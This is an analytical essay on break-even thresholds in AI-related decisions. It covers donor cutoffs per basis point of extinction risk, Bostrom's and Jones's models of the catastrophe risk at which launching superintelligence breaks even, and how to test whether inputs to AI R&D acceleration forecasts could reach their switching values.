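According to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that research should pay in that case. But the 73% includes safety work and other internal uses. If these account for more than 9 percentage points, the research share is below the 64% switching value and customers should pay instead. The 64% also comes from a scenario with assumed risks and growth rates, so it is more useful for showing which figure to look up in a company's accounts than for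 setting the actual threshold.

### Cutoffs for philanthropists

Donors who want to reduce the risk of extinction usually think in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If each of 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, reducing the risk by one basis point is worth $340 billion to the United States. A sensible donor would not pay that much, because other projects achieve the same reduction for far less. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, compares this to buying headphones. Someone who would pay $6,000 for a good pair if they had to should still buy an excellent pair for under $500.

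He therefore derives cutoffs from what money can buy. Dividing the $3 billion to $15 billion that he thought donors had available by a total extinction risk of 7% to 30% gives about $5.4 million per basis point, and he would enthusiastically fund anything cheaper. For an upper limit, he imagines a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for decades and removes all risk, at about $3 billion per basis point. He would reject anything more expensive. For a figure in between, he estimates what technical AI safety research has achieved per dollar.

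| Cutoff | Price per basis point | Cut in risk that a $10 million grant must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the United States | $340 billion | 3 in a billion |
| NunoSempere's upper limit | $3 billion | 3 in 10 million |
| His median for AI safety research | $26.7 million | 4 in 100,000 |
| His ambitious cutoff | $5.4 million | 2 in 10,000 |

NunoSempere wrote the piece some years before he published it in July 2026, and the amount of money available to donors may have changed a good deal since. The ambitious cutoff is proportional to that amount.

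The choice of average also matters a lot in his safety research estimate. The median price is $26.7 million per basis point, but the mean price is $93.8 billion, far above his upper limit. A donor who relied on that mean would reject the field NunoSempere uses as a benchmark. The mean price is the wrong average because a few scenarios in which research achieves almost nothing have extremely high prices. A donor with a fixed budget should instead average the risk removed per dollar. The estimate's mean for that is 0.136 basis points per $1 million, or one basis point for about $7.4 million.

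Averaging the cost per basis point across scenarios can overstate the cost of reducing risk. Suppose $1 million is equally likely to remove one basis point of risk or a thousandth of a basis point. The cost is $1 million per basis point in the first case and $1 billion in the second, so the average is about $500 million. But the expected reduction is about half a basis point, so the donor pays about $2 million per expected basis point.

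### What the donor compares it with, and what comes later

The cutoff also depends on how else the money could be spent. In a 2023 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy compared projects to prevent extinction with malaria nets, counting only people alive in the next 120 to 180 years. A project has to reduce extinction risk by about 0.16 basis points per $1 billion to do as much good per dollar as nets, and by 1.5 basis points to do ten times as much. To match campaigns to free hens from cages, it has to reduce the risk by nearly 10 basis points per $1 billion, if the donor accepts Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much hens can feel.

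Duffy then allowed for donors who dislike the chance of doing harm. One of her hypothetical projects removes an average of 6.9 basis points of risk per $1 billion and does about 40 times as much good as bed nets. But it has an 80% chance of having no effect, and if it does have an effect, there is a 45% chance that it raises the risk. With even mild aversion to making things worse, she rates it below doing nothing. A project that removes only 1.6 basis points but rarely backfires still rates above doing nothing. A break-even analysis for such donors therefore needs a separate switching value for the chance of backfiring.

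If the analysis counts the distant future, the result also depends on extinction risk in later centuries, which the project doesn't change. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* builds on a model by Ord, Thorstad and Adamczewski in which every century is equally valuable. If each later century carries an extinction risk of r, surviving this one is worth 1/r centuries on average. Reducing this century's risk by one basis point is therefore worth 0.01/r years of the world as it is now.

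If r is 20%, reducing risk by one basis point is worth 18 days. If the danger passes and r falls to 1%, the same reduction is worth a year. So people who expect risk to stay high forever should value each basis point of reduction less, though many of them assume the opposite.

Duffy estimates that nets buy a healthy year for about $52. If we count 8 billion people at 0.85 healthy years each, a basis point of risk reduction is worth about $18 billion in the first case and $360 billion in the second. A project that costs $50 billion per basis point (say, $50 million to cut risk by one in 10 million) then beats nets only if r is below about 7%.

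Muñoz Morán finds that the value of the same proportional cut in risk varies by about eight orders of magnitude, depending on how risk and the value of each year change over time. A donor who counts the distant future can therefore get almost any cutoff by changing the assumptions about later centuries. Duffy avoids this problem by using a shorter horizon, which leaves out most of the people the project might save.

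## Break-even catastrophe risk for launching or delaying superintelligence

Safety spending lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe but won't eliminate it, so someone still has to decide whether to launch very capable AI. That decision also has a break-even value, which is the catastrophe probability at which the expected benefits of launching equal the expected losses. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) calculated this probability for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

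Bostrom argues that refusing to launch is dangerous too. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them, including those of old age. He therefore compares launching to risky surgery for a fatal condition and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

### Launch now or never

Suppose people have L₀ years left on average without superintelligence and L₁ years with it, and that a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × L₁ > L₀, which rearranges to

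x < 1 − L₀ / L₁

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, roughly the gap between world life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He sets L₁ at 1,400 years, how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. The break-even catastrophe probability is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even probability would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

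Life after a successful launch might also be better. If q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after, the rule becomes x < 1 − (q₀ × L₀) / (q₁ × L₁).

| Years left after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Bostrom admits that he chose the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily, but for moderate risks the conclusion would hold even if the figure were far lower. Its switching value is L₀ / (1 − x), where x is the probability of catastrophe and L₀ is the average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence. At a 20% catastrophe probability, launching breaks even if people would live another 50 years on average after a successful launch, and at 50% they would need 80.

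The 80-year case is a coin flip between doubling your remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom says few people would take that bet. Under the simple rule, taking it and refusing it are equally good, so most people must be more cautious than the rule implies.

### When to launch

Waiting is also an option, because safety research may lower the risk. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 (2.5%) a year before launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The catastrophe probability p falls by a fixed percentage each year. If that percentage is g, the continuous rate of decline is r = −ln(1 − g). Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

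p × r > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

The left side is the catastrophe risk that a year of waiting removes. The right side is the chance of dying during that year for people who would have survived the launch, less a small allowance for the year of life they enjoy while waiting. Solving for p gives the level at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If safety work achieves nothing, r is zero and p* is 97%, as before. If it removes 10% of the risk each year, r is 0.105 and p* is 18.6%. At that rate, a 50% risk takes ln(0.50/0.186) / 0.105, or 9.4 years, to fall to 18.6%.

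| Risk removed each year | Launch once the risk is below | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% | Best wait from 80% | Best wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

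The 31.4 years in the second row corrects an error in the original table, which has 14.3 years there, the same as the cell beside it. A reader who rebuilt the model reported the mistake in the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the formula also gives 31.4 years.

An early launch is best when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. If progress is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. If it is very fast, a short wait removes nearly all the risk. At a 50% risk, waiting is worthwhile only if safety work removes more than 2.3% of the risk a year. The best wait then rises to a peak of about 9.6 years, when safety work removes 7% or 8% a year, and falls to about a year at 99%. At lower risks, progress has to be faster to justify any wait, with thresholds of 9% a year at a 20% risk and 37% a year at a 5% risk.

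Bostrom also maps the best delay against the starting risk and the rate of progress, with contours joining the combinations that have the same best delay. The contour for zero delay is a switching curve, because it is best to launch at once on one side of it and to wait on the other.

Each year's rerun of the model gives a wait one year shorter, because the launch threshold p* doesn't depend on the date and the risk falls toward it. One commenter worried that rerunning the model each year would give the same delay each time, so the launch would never happen, but that would be true only if the risk stayed the same.

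The threshold depends on age. If 10% of the risk is removed each year, it is about 54% for someone with 8 years left to live and 13% for someone with 60, so a single launch date can't suit both. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch, and that a policy giving priority to the worst off would bring the date forward.

### Discounting, quality and caution

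Bostrom then adds assumptions one at a time. The first is a discount rate of 3% a year, for people who simply care less about the distant future. It shrinks 1,400 years to about 33 discounted years, but 40 years only to 18. The second makes life after launch twice as good. The third makes each extra year worth less than the one before, by valuing a life of X discounted years at X to the power 0.74, in line with surveys of how people trade off length of life. His formulas give these break-even values for launching now rather than never:

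| Assumptions | Break-even catastrophe probability |
|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% |
| With a 3% discount rate | 44% |
| With life after launch also twice as good | 72% |
| With extra years also worth less and less | 61% |

The discount rate matters most, but it would have to be about 22% a year for the first model's break-even value to reach 10%, and hardly anyone would defend a rate that high.

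In the timing model, a higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the best wait before launch. These examples assume a risk of catastrophe that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If life after launch is no better than now, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 years to 12.5, because the centuries of life to be gained count for less. If life after launch is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

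Some of the long waits are, in effect, decisions not to launch. With a 3% discount rate, a 50% catastrophe risk and safety progress of 0.1% a year, the best wait is 142 years. At the model's death rate, fewer than 3% of people now alive would live to see the launch.

In a further version, the pace of safety work varies. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after researchers have a finished system to study. He assumes that the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. For a system five years away, with the risk falling by 5% a year until then, the best pause once the system exists is about nine months if launching today would carry a 20% risk, and 1.3 years if it would carry a 50% risk. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly and then take time before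 deploying it.

The recommended pauses largely follow from those assumptions. Of the 44 nonzero pauses in his table of eight scenarios, 32 last exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, which are the ends of the three faster phases. The threshold for launching jumps each time safety work slows down, so the best time to launch is often when a slowdown begins. Someone who expects the fast phases to last three years would often get a recommended pause of three years.

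Nobody would know the true risk at that point, so Bostrom also models safety tests that a riskier system is more likely to fail. The decision maker launches early after several passes and waits after failures. In one scenario, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%.

### Jones on growth and longer lives

These calculations leave out wealth, which Jones (2023) weighs against extinction risk in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He values a year of life in the United States at about six years of average consumption. Suppose that running advanced AI for another year permanently raises consumption by 10% but has a probability δ of killing everyone. For each year of life, the gain is worth 0.1 years of consumption and the expected loss 6δ, so running it is worthwhile only if δ is below about 1.7%.

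If the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, people should run it for a while and then stop, because a year of life becomes worth more consumption as they get richer. How soon they should stop depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and Jones finds it best to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much wellbeing as the one before, and it is best to stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4%.

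His second model has a single risk at launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, growth rises to 10%, or consumption becomes infinite at once (a "singularity"), and the death rate may halve. The break-even risks are:

| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity, same death rate | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
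| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, however much people consume, so even infinite wealth justifies little risk at a γ of 2 or 3. The break-even risk changes fastest when γ is between 1 and 2. The forum post *modifying jones ai dilemma model* puts people's measured γ at around 1.5. At that value, Jones's equation gives a break-even risk of about 10% for 10% growth with no change in the death rate.

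Halving the death rate matters much more at a γ of 2 or 3, because the model puts no such ceiling on the value of extra years of life. Bostrom's rule accounts for nearly all of the effect. Jones in effect discounts the future by 1% a year on top of the death rate, so a life is worth 1/0.02 = 50 discounted years without AI and 1/0.015 = 67 with it. Longer lives alone therefore give a break-even risk of 1 − 50/67, or 25%. Faster growth adds only 4 percentage points at a γ of 2 and 1.5 at a γ of 3. Someone who expects AI to bring mainly wealth should therefore tolerate far less risk than someone who expects it to bring longer lives.

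### Objections to the 97%

Bostrom's rule counts only people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that the rule leaves out everyone who would live later and most of what living people want beyond their own wellbeing, such as a future for humanity. He thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does state its limits, but Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" and fears policymakers will act on the numbers anyway.

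Bostrom answered similar criticism under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he chose the scope deliberately and would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He sees that view as one part of a more complicated ethics and thinks it is worth working out separately, as he did for future generations in earlier papers. This is a fair defence of the calculation, and the paper's conclusion restates the limit. But the surgery comparison holds only within that limit, because a failed operation kills one patient and leaves the patient's children alive.

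Commenters on the forum pointed out other odd implications, including that every earlier generation should also have gambled under the rule. Anyone with 40 years left who could gain 1,400 should accept a 96% chance of human extinction, whatever the century, and humanity would not have survived many such bets. They also objected that the rule treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider the second outcome less bad, because the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom replied that 97% is only the risk at which launching no longer raises life expectancy, and that he does not call it acceptable. Jones makes the same assumption in his model, and notes that people who reject it may want lower break-even risks.

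Another commenter tested how much the timing results depend on pure self-interest by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best launch date moves from 8 months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. Waiting much longer than the best date under pure self-interest shortens the life expectancy of people now alive fairly little, so a small concern for others is enough to change the best date. Pannell made the same point about farm models, in which a wrong choice may reduce the payoff very little.

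A further objection is that people might live much longer without superintelligence, thanks to ordinary medicine or less capable AI. Bostrom agrees that this would justify longer pauses. In the scenario with the system five years away, a fall in the death rate to 1 in 1,400 when the system arrives would lengthen the best pause at a 50% risk from 1.3 years to 6.3. But he gives no probability that it will happen. His simple rule can include one. If π is the chance that people will reach 1,400 years without superintelligence, the break-even catastrophe probability becomes

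97% × (1 − π)

If π is one half, the break-even risk halves from 97% to about 49%. It would fall to 10% only if π were about 90%, so longevity medicine weakens the case for launching but probably can't overturn it at moderate risks.

### Adding a term for the future

Counting future people can overturn it. The following extension is not in Bostrom's paper. Suppose that humanity's future is worth F life-years for each person now alive, and that it survives unless a catastrophe destroys it. Launching is then worthwhile if (1 − x) × (L₁ + F) > L₀ + F, so the break-even catastrophe probability is

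x = (L₁ − L₀) / (L₁ + F) = 1,360 / (1,400 + F)

| F, in life-years per living person | Break-even catastrophe probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1,320 | 50% |
| 5,400 | 20% |
| 12,200 | 10% |
| 134,600 | 1% |

If a future year of life counts as much as a present one, F is the number of years humanity would last at its present size. An F of 12,200 is about the number of years people have farmed. If a future year of life counts a tenth as much, humanity would have to last ten times as long to reach the same 10%.

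The formula also covers outcomes worse than death, which several commenters thought Bostrom had neglected. If a failed launch left each person with a life as bad as F good years are good, the break-even probability would be the same.

F has an even larger effect on timing, because future people lose nothing by a short delay and gain from a safer launch. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, people who count only themselves should launch once the risk is below 19%. At an F of 12,200, that threshold falls to about 2.3%.

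All this assumes that the future would be equally good without superintelligence. If it is worth F₀ without a launch and F₁ after a successful one, the break-even probability is

1 − (L₀ + F₀) / (L₁ + F₁)

When the future is very large, the break-even probability is close to 1 − F₀/F₁. If humanity had a 20% chance of destroying itself in a way that superintelligence would prevent, F₀ would be 80% of F₁ and the break-even probability would stay near 20%, however much anyone valued the future. Similarly, in Jones's singularity case with γ at 2, giving more weight to the future cuts the break-even risk from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't change the death rate, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate, because every later generation also lives longer. F₀ should also include the possibility of launching later, which brings it closer to F₁ and makes waiting more attractive.

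Suppose two people agree that the catastrophe probability is 20% and that the future would be equally good either way. One values the future at 1,320 life-years per living person, which gives a break-even probability of 50%, and would launch. The other values it at 12,200, which gives 10%, and would not. The switching value for F, the value of the future, is 5,400. A better estimate of the catastrophe probability would lead them to the same decision only if it were below 10% or above 50%. Between those values, their decisions differ because they disagree about how much the lives of people not yet born are worth, which no safety test can measure.

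## Judging whether an input could reach its switching value

Kokotajlo's forecast that Automated Coder will arrive before 2030 fails if the doubling time is above 9.4 months or if today's uplift is below 1.07x. Both figures come from rearranging the uplift formula, which doesn't show how likely either input is to be that far from his estimate. To judge that, an analyst puts the distances on a common scale, gathers evidence about each input that is independent of the forecast, and estimates the chance that the true value lies beyond the switching value. Finally, the analyst considers how serious the consequences of a wrong choice would be.

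### A common scale

Percentage changes are easy to calculate, but they mean different things for different inputs.

| Input | Base case | Switching value | Percentage change | Change as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 5 months | 9.4 months | 88% higher | 1.9 times longer |
| Uplift now | 2x | 1.07x | 46% lower | extra speed divided by 13.5 |
| Uplift needed | 20x | 257x | nearly 1,200% higher | extra speed multiplied by 13.5 |

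The ratios are more informative than the percentages, because the model multiplies the extra speed at each doubling. By ratio, the doubling time is closest to its switching value. Today's uplift needs the smallest percentage change to flip the forecast, but an uplift of 2x can fall by only 50% before AI is no help at all, so a 46% fall is nearly the largest possible. Odds are a better scale for probabilities, because going from 97% to 99% is a change of about 2% but triples the odds.

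A switching value expressed as a ratio to the median still has to be compared with how wrong the input could be. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for today's uplift is 1.04x, which makes the extra speed 25 times smaller than at his median. The switching value is 13.5 times smaller, so it is above that bound. He and his colleagues considered doubling times from about two to five months, so the switching value of 9.4 months is outside their range even though it is less than twice his median.

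### The chance that the doubling time exceeds 9.4 months

A lognormal distribution suits an input like this. It is a bell curve for ratios, so the true value is as likely to be more than 1.5 times the median as less than the median divided by 1.5. Its spread is the standard deviation of the input's natural logarithm. The two spreads below are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer depends on the spread.

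| Assumed spread | Two-thirds chance that the doubling time is between | Distance to 9.4 months | Chance of exceeding 9.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3.5 and 7.1 months | 0.63 / 0.35 = 1.8 standard deviations | 4% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 and 8.2 months | 0.63 / 0.5 = 1.3 standard deviations | 10% |

The 0.63 is the natural logarithm of 9.4/5. To choose between the spreads, an analyst needs evidence that could have contradicted the forecast. Someone who expects Automated Coder in 2028 and infers from that that the doubling time must be about five months has learned nothing about the doubling time. The surveys of Anthropic's staff are evidence, but Kokotajlo's estimate is partly based on them, so other sources are more useful as a check.

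METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly from outside the leading AI companies. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. In *My picture of the present in AI*, written in April 2026, Greenblatt judged that the speed-up for research engineers at the leading companies had risen from about 1.4x at the start of the year to about 1.6x.

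Kwa bases a third estimate on the amount of code merged. Compared with the years before 2025, each Anthropic contributor merged 2.5 times as much code in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times as much in the second. He assumes that coding takes half of a researcher's time and that nothing else gets faster. Under a standard economic formula, research output is then multiplied by the square root of the increase in code, which gives 1.6x, 2.4x and 2.8x.

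| Evidence | Change in uplift | Implied doubling time of the extra speed |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of Anthropic's staff | 1.25x to 4x in 7 months | 2 months |
| Kwa's figures for code | 1.6x to 2.8x in 6 months | 3.6 months |
| Greenblatt's judgement | 1.4x to 1.6x in 3 months | 5.1 months |
| METR's survey, looking back | 1.3x to 2x in 12 months | 6.9 months |
| METR's survey, looking ahead | 2x to 2.5x in 12 months | 20 months |

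The first four rows are all below 9.4 months, but this is less certain than it appears from the table. Greenblatt's two figures are rounded, and if they were really 1.45x and 1.55x, the doubling time would be over 10 months. Kwa's last two quarters alone give about 8 months.

The scatter among the first four rows corresponds to a spread of about 0.5, which favours 10% over 4%. Adding the last row raises the spread to nearly 0.9 and the chance of exceeding 9.4 months to about 23%. Only that row is about the future, which is what the forecast needs, but it is weak evidence because the respondents were guessing about their own work and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. An analyst could reasonably give it some weight and end up a little above 10%.

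### Evidence on today's uplift

Estimates of today's uplift range from 1.04x to 4x, largely because people measured it differently. The lowest comes from randomised trials. In METR (2026), experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The second began that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, a speed-up of about 1.2x. The new recruits took 4% less time, a speed-up of 1.04x.

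METR thinks these results are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalyzes the data and finds a 6% speed-up across the whole sample, and about 20% when it deliberately favors the kinds of developers and tasks that gain most.

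Surveys probably err in the other direction. Anthropic's 4x comes from a Slack poll of 130 people, and METR suspects that respondents estimate how long their current tasks would take without AI, including tasks they would not have done without it. In METR's own survey, the median speedup was 3x, while three questions about the value of the work gave medians of 1.4x to 2x. People also misjudge their own speed: developers in the early-2025 trial thought AI had cut their time by about 20%, which was wrong by about 40 percentage points.

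That error can serve as a crude stress test. An uplift of 4x means work takes 75% less time. Subtracting 40 percentage points leaves 35% less time, or an uplift of about 1.5x. The same correction reduces a survey answer of 2x to about 1.1x, barely above the switching value. This correction is probably too large, since part of the error came from developers who were new to the tools, and Anthropic's staff are not.

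In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt estimated how much faster staff without AI would have to work for the company to do as well as it does with AI. His guess in April was 1.55x overall and 1.75x for research engineering, close to the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues cited in August. If the survey's 4x figure were true in this sense, he said, his median for Automated Coder would move from four years away to 1.3 years away.

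Estimates based on code output are higher. Kwa puts the uplift at about 2.5x, but says it could be below 2x if, for example, AI writes longer code for the same result or people write code of little value. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. For Kwa's formula to give 1.07x, useful code would have to have increased by about 15% rather than eightfold, so seven-eighths of the new code would have to be padding. Epoch AI also found signs of rising output among 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository. The share of working days on which they merged work that would have taken more than 24 hours unaided rose from 2% to 8% in a year. But AI models estimated the unaided times, and Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved.

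Two measurements from late 2026 are better suited to the question. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster, and randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the other group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. Since everyone had an AI, nobody had a reason to refuse. The pilot had no group without AI, but Fable 5's uplift over no AI could be as low as 1.07x only if Opus 4.6 slowed people down by about 40%. The main weakness is that the pilot covers one task with a clear score, the kind at which AI does best.

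The other is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which measured the pace of the company's progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives its main figures. Scores on a combined benchmark have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR guesses that about 80% of the extra speed is due to AI, in line with the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues drew from the report. Redwood Research offers a rough conversion from the speed of labour, X, to the speed of AI progress:

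progress = ⅔ × X^0.55 + ⅓

A progress speed-up of 1.7x corresponds to an X of nearly 4x. METR's estimate falls to 1.4x when it includes models from other developers, which gives an X of about 2x. The lowest figure from any of its alternative analyses, 1.1x, still gives an X of about 1.2x. Counting from November, the switching value of today's uplift is 1.10x, which would speed up progress by under 4%. AI would have to account for only about a twenty-fifth of the acceleration METR measured, rather than four-fifths. METR's evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. But the distance to the switching value leaves room for a good deal of error.

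### When a low estimate reaches the switching value

The new recruits' 1.04x is below 1.07x, so a reader who believes that AI was speeding up engineers at the leading company by only 4% in September 2026 should reject the forecast.

There are good reasons to reject the trial's low result of 1.04x. Besides the selection problem, the trial studied open-source developers, not an AI company's staff, and it did so in late 2025. If uplift was 1.04x in November 2025, ten months of growth at Kokotajlo's pace would have quadrupled the extra speed, raising uplift to 1.16x by September 2026, when the forecast starts. Automated Coder would then arrive in July 2029, and the adjusted result would no longer reach the switching value.

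The margin is thin, however. Starting from an uplift of 1.04x in November 2025, the doubling time has to be below 5.6 months for Automated Coder to arrive before 2030, and the 6.9 months implied by METR's survey would delay it until December 2030. The 1.04x and 6.9-month figures each come from a real study, but together they predict an uplift of only 1.13x in November 2026, which is hard to reconcile with either of METR's late-2026 measurements. Inputs that move together have to be checked as a pair against all the evidence, because a combination can be indefensible even when each value is defensible.

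The trial's uncertainty causes a different problem, because the new recruits' results are consistent with anything from a speed-up of 1.18x to a slowdown of 0.92x. Below 1x the extra speed is negative, and the formula gives no date. An analyst who draws today's uplift from that interval has to decide how to treat draws below 1x, and counting them as "never" would flip many forecasts for a reason unrelated to AI's future.

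If today's uplift has a median of 2x and the typical error in the extra speed is a factor of four (another assumption), the chance that the uplift is below 1.07x is about 3%. The chance that the doubling time is above 9.4 months was 4% on the narrower spread. If both inputs are drawn independently at random, Automated Coder arrives after the start of 2030 about 10% of the time. This is higher than either chance alone because many pairs of moderate errors also push its arrival past that date. With the wider spread for the doubling time, the figure is about 15%. Kokotajlo's published forecast gives a little over 10% for the same outcome.

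### Bounds and comparison cases

Regulators face the same difficulty when they know what a benefit would have to be worth to justify a rule but not what it is worth. In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014), who had run the White House office that reviews regulations, proposed three ways to keep break-even analysis from being "not much more than a description or a hunch".

The best way to judge whether an input could reach its switching value is to find a bound on the input. In Sunstein's example, a property company doesn't know what its flats will rent for, but it needs more than $800 a month and less desirable flats nearby rent for $900, so it can go ahead without estimating the rent. Similar reasoning works for today's uplift. Fable 5 was 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6, which is a tougher baseline than no AI, so the uplift over no AI should be at least 1.8 times.

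Where no bound is available, Sunstein suggests comparing the unknown with something that already has a value. In 2014, the US Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new vehicles, although on most reasonable assumptions the benefits it could price were at least $200 million lower than the costs. It pointed to other benefits, including sparing parents the anguish of killing their own child. At the $9 million the government then used for a statistical life, those benefits would have to be worth as much as preventing about 22 deaths. Readers can judge whether that is plausible, though Sunstein notes that the Department made no formal break-even calculation. For the doubling time, one comparison is the length of software task that AI can complete. The AI Futures Project now puts the doubling time of that length at four months. This is a different quantity, but it doesn't support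 a figure above nine months.

If both fail, the analyst can only state the condition under which the conclusion holds and explain what information is missing. In the Automated Coder case, the conclusion holds if the uplift needed is below 257x.

### Ranges chosen after the result

All these probabilities depend on ranges that someone chose, and it is easy to choose a range that gives the answer you want. An analyst could defend assuming a spread of 0.35, which gives 4% and makes the forecast look secure, but could also defend including the survey respondents' expectations, which gives 23%.

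In August, Lifland and colleagues said they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views when choosing their inputs, though they tried not to look at the results while doing so. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs. His median for Automated Coder is January 2030, almost exactly on the cutoff, so a small unconscious bias in either direction could decide which side it falls on. The same bias would matter much less for Kokotajlo, whose median is more than two years earlier.

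Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on uplift, revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete, gave him nearly the same date, and he counted this as some reason for more confidence. He hadn't worked out the results in his head first. But he guessed the inputs to all three, and someone who already expects Automated Coder around 2028 may find the inputs that produce that date the most natural ones for each method. The agreement would be stronger evidence if three people who hadn't discussed it had each set the inputs for one method.

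The simplest way to keep the switching value from influencing an input's plausible range is to write down the range, and the evidence for it, before solving for the switching value. An analyst who has already solved for it can ask someone who hasn't seen the result for a range, or use one published for another purpose.

### What a wrong choice would cost

Pannell warned that a change of decision may make little difference to the outcome, but that even an unlikely change can matter a great deal. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, criticised the usual sensitivity measures in medicine for reflecting only how likely a decision is to change. The outcome often differs little when the decision does change, so these measures can greatly overstate how much a decision depends on an input.

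They recommend a measure that accounts for both. The expected value of perfect information is the average gain from learning an input's true value before deciding. It equals

chance that knowing the value would change the decision × average gain when it does

Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, reanalyzed a published comparison of treatments for a throat cancer. The best treatment, surgery followed by radiation, gave 108 extra quality-adjusted weeks of life. The original analysts had varied the inputs and judged the choice sensitive to five of them, because plausible values came near or crossed a threshold. Felli and Hazen gave every input a probability distribution and simulated the decision. Knowing the exact value of any one of the five would have raised the expected gain by less than 1.3 weeks. The input most worth knowing was the chance of disease-free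 survival after radiation alone, which the original analysts had not flagged.

The hypothetical plan to train safety researchers shows the opposite case. On Kokotajlo's other inputs, spending $1 billion on it yields $3.4 billion in benefits only if the doubling time exceeds 9.4 months. If the chance of that is 4%, the plan isn't worth funding. But there is a 4% chance that learning the true doubling time first would show that the plan would gain $2.4 billion after its cost, so the information is worth a little under $100 million. If the chance is 10%, the information is worth about $250 million.

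Suppose the company building a data centre for January 2029 must choose between two contractors, and the wrong choice would cost it $5 million. The switching value is 6.6 months, and on the narrower spread there is a 21% chance that the doubling time exceeds it. This decision is five times as likely to flip as the decision about the researchers, but the information is worth only about $1 million to the company. Ranking the two decisions by how close the doubling time is to its switching value would therefore direct most of the research effort to the contractor decision, where the information is worth less.

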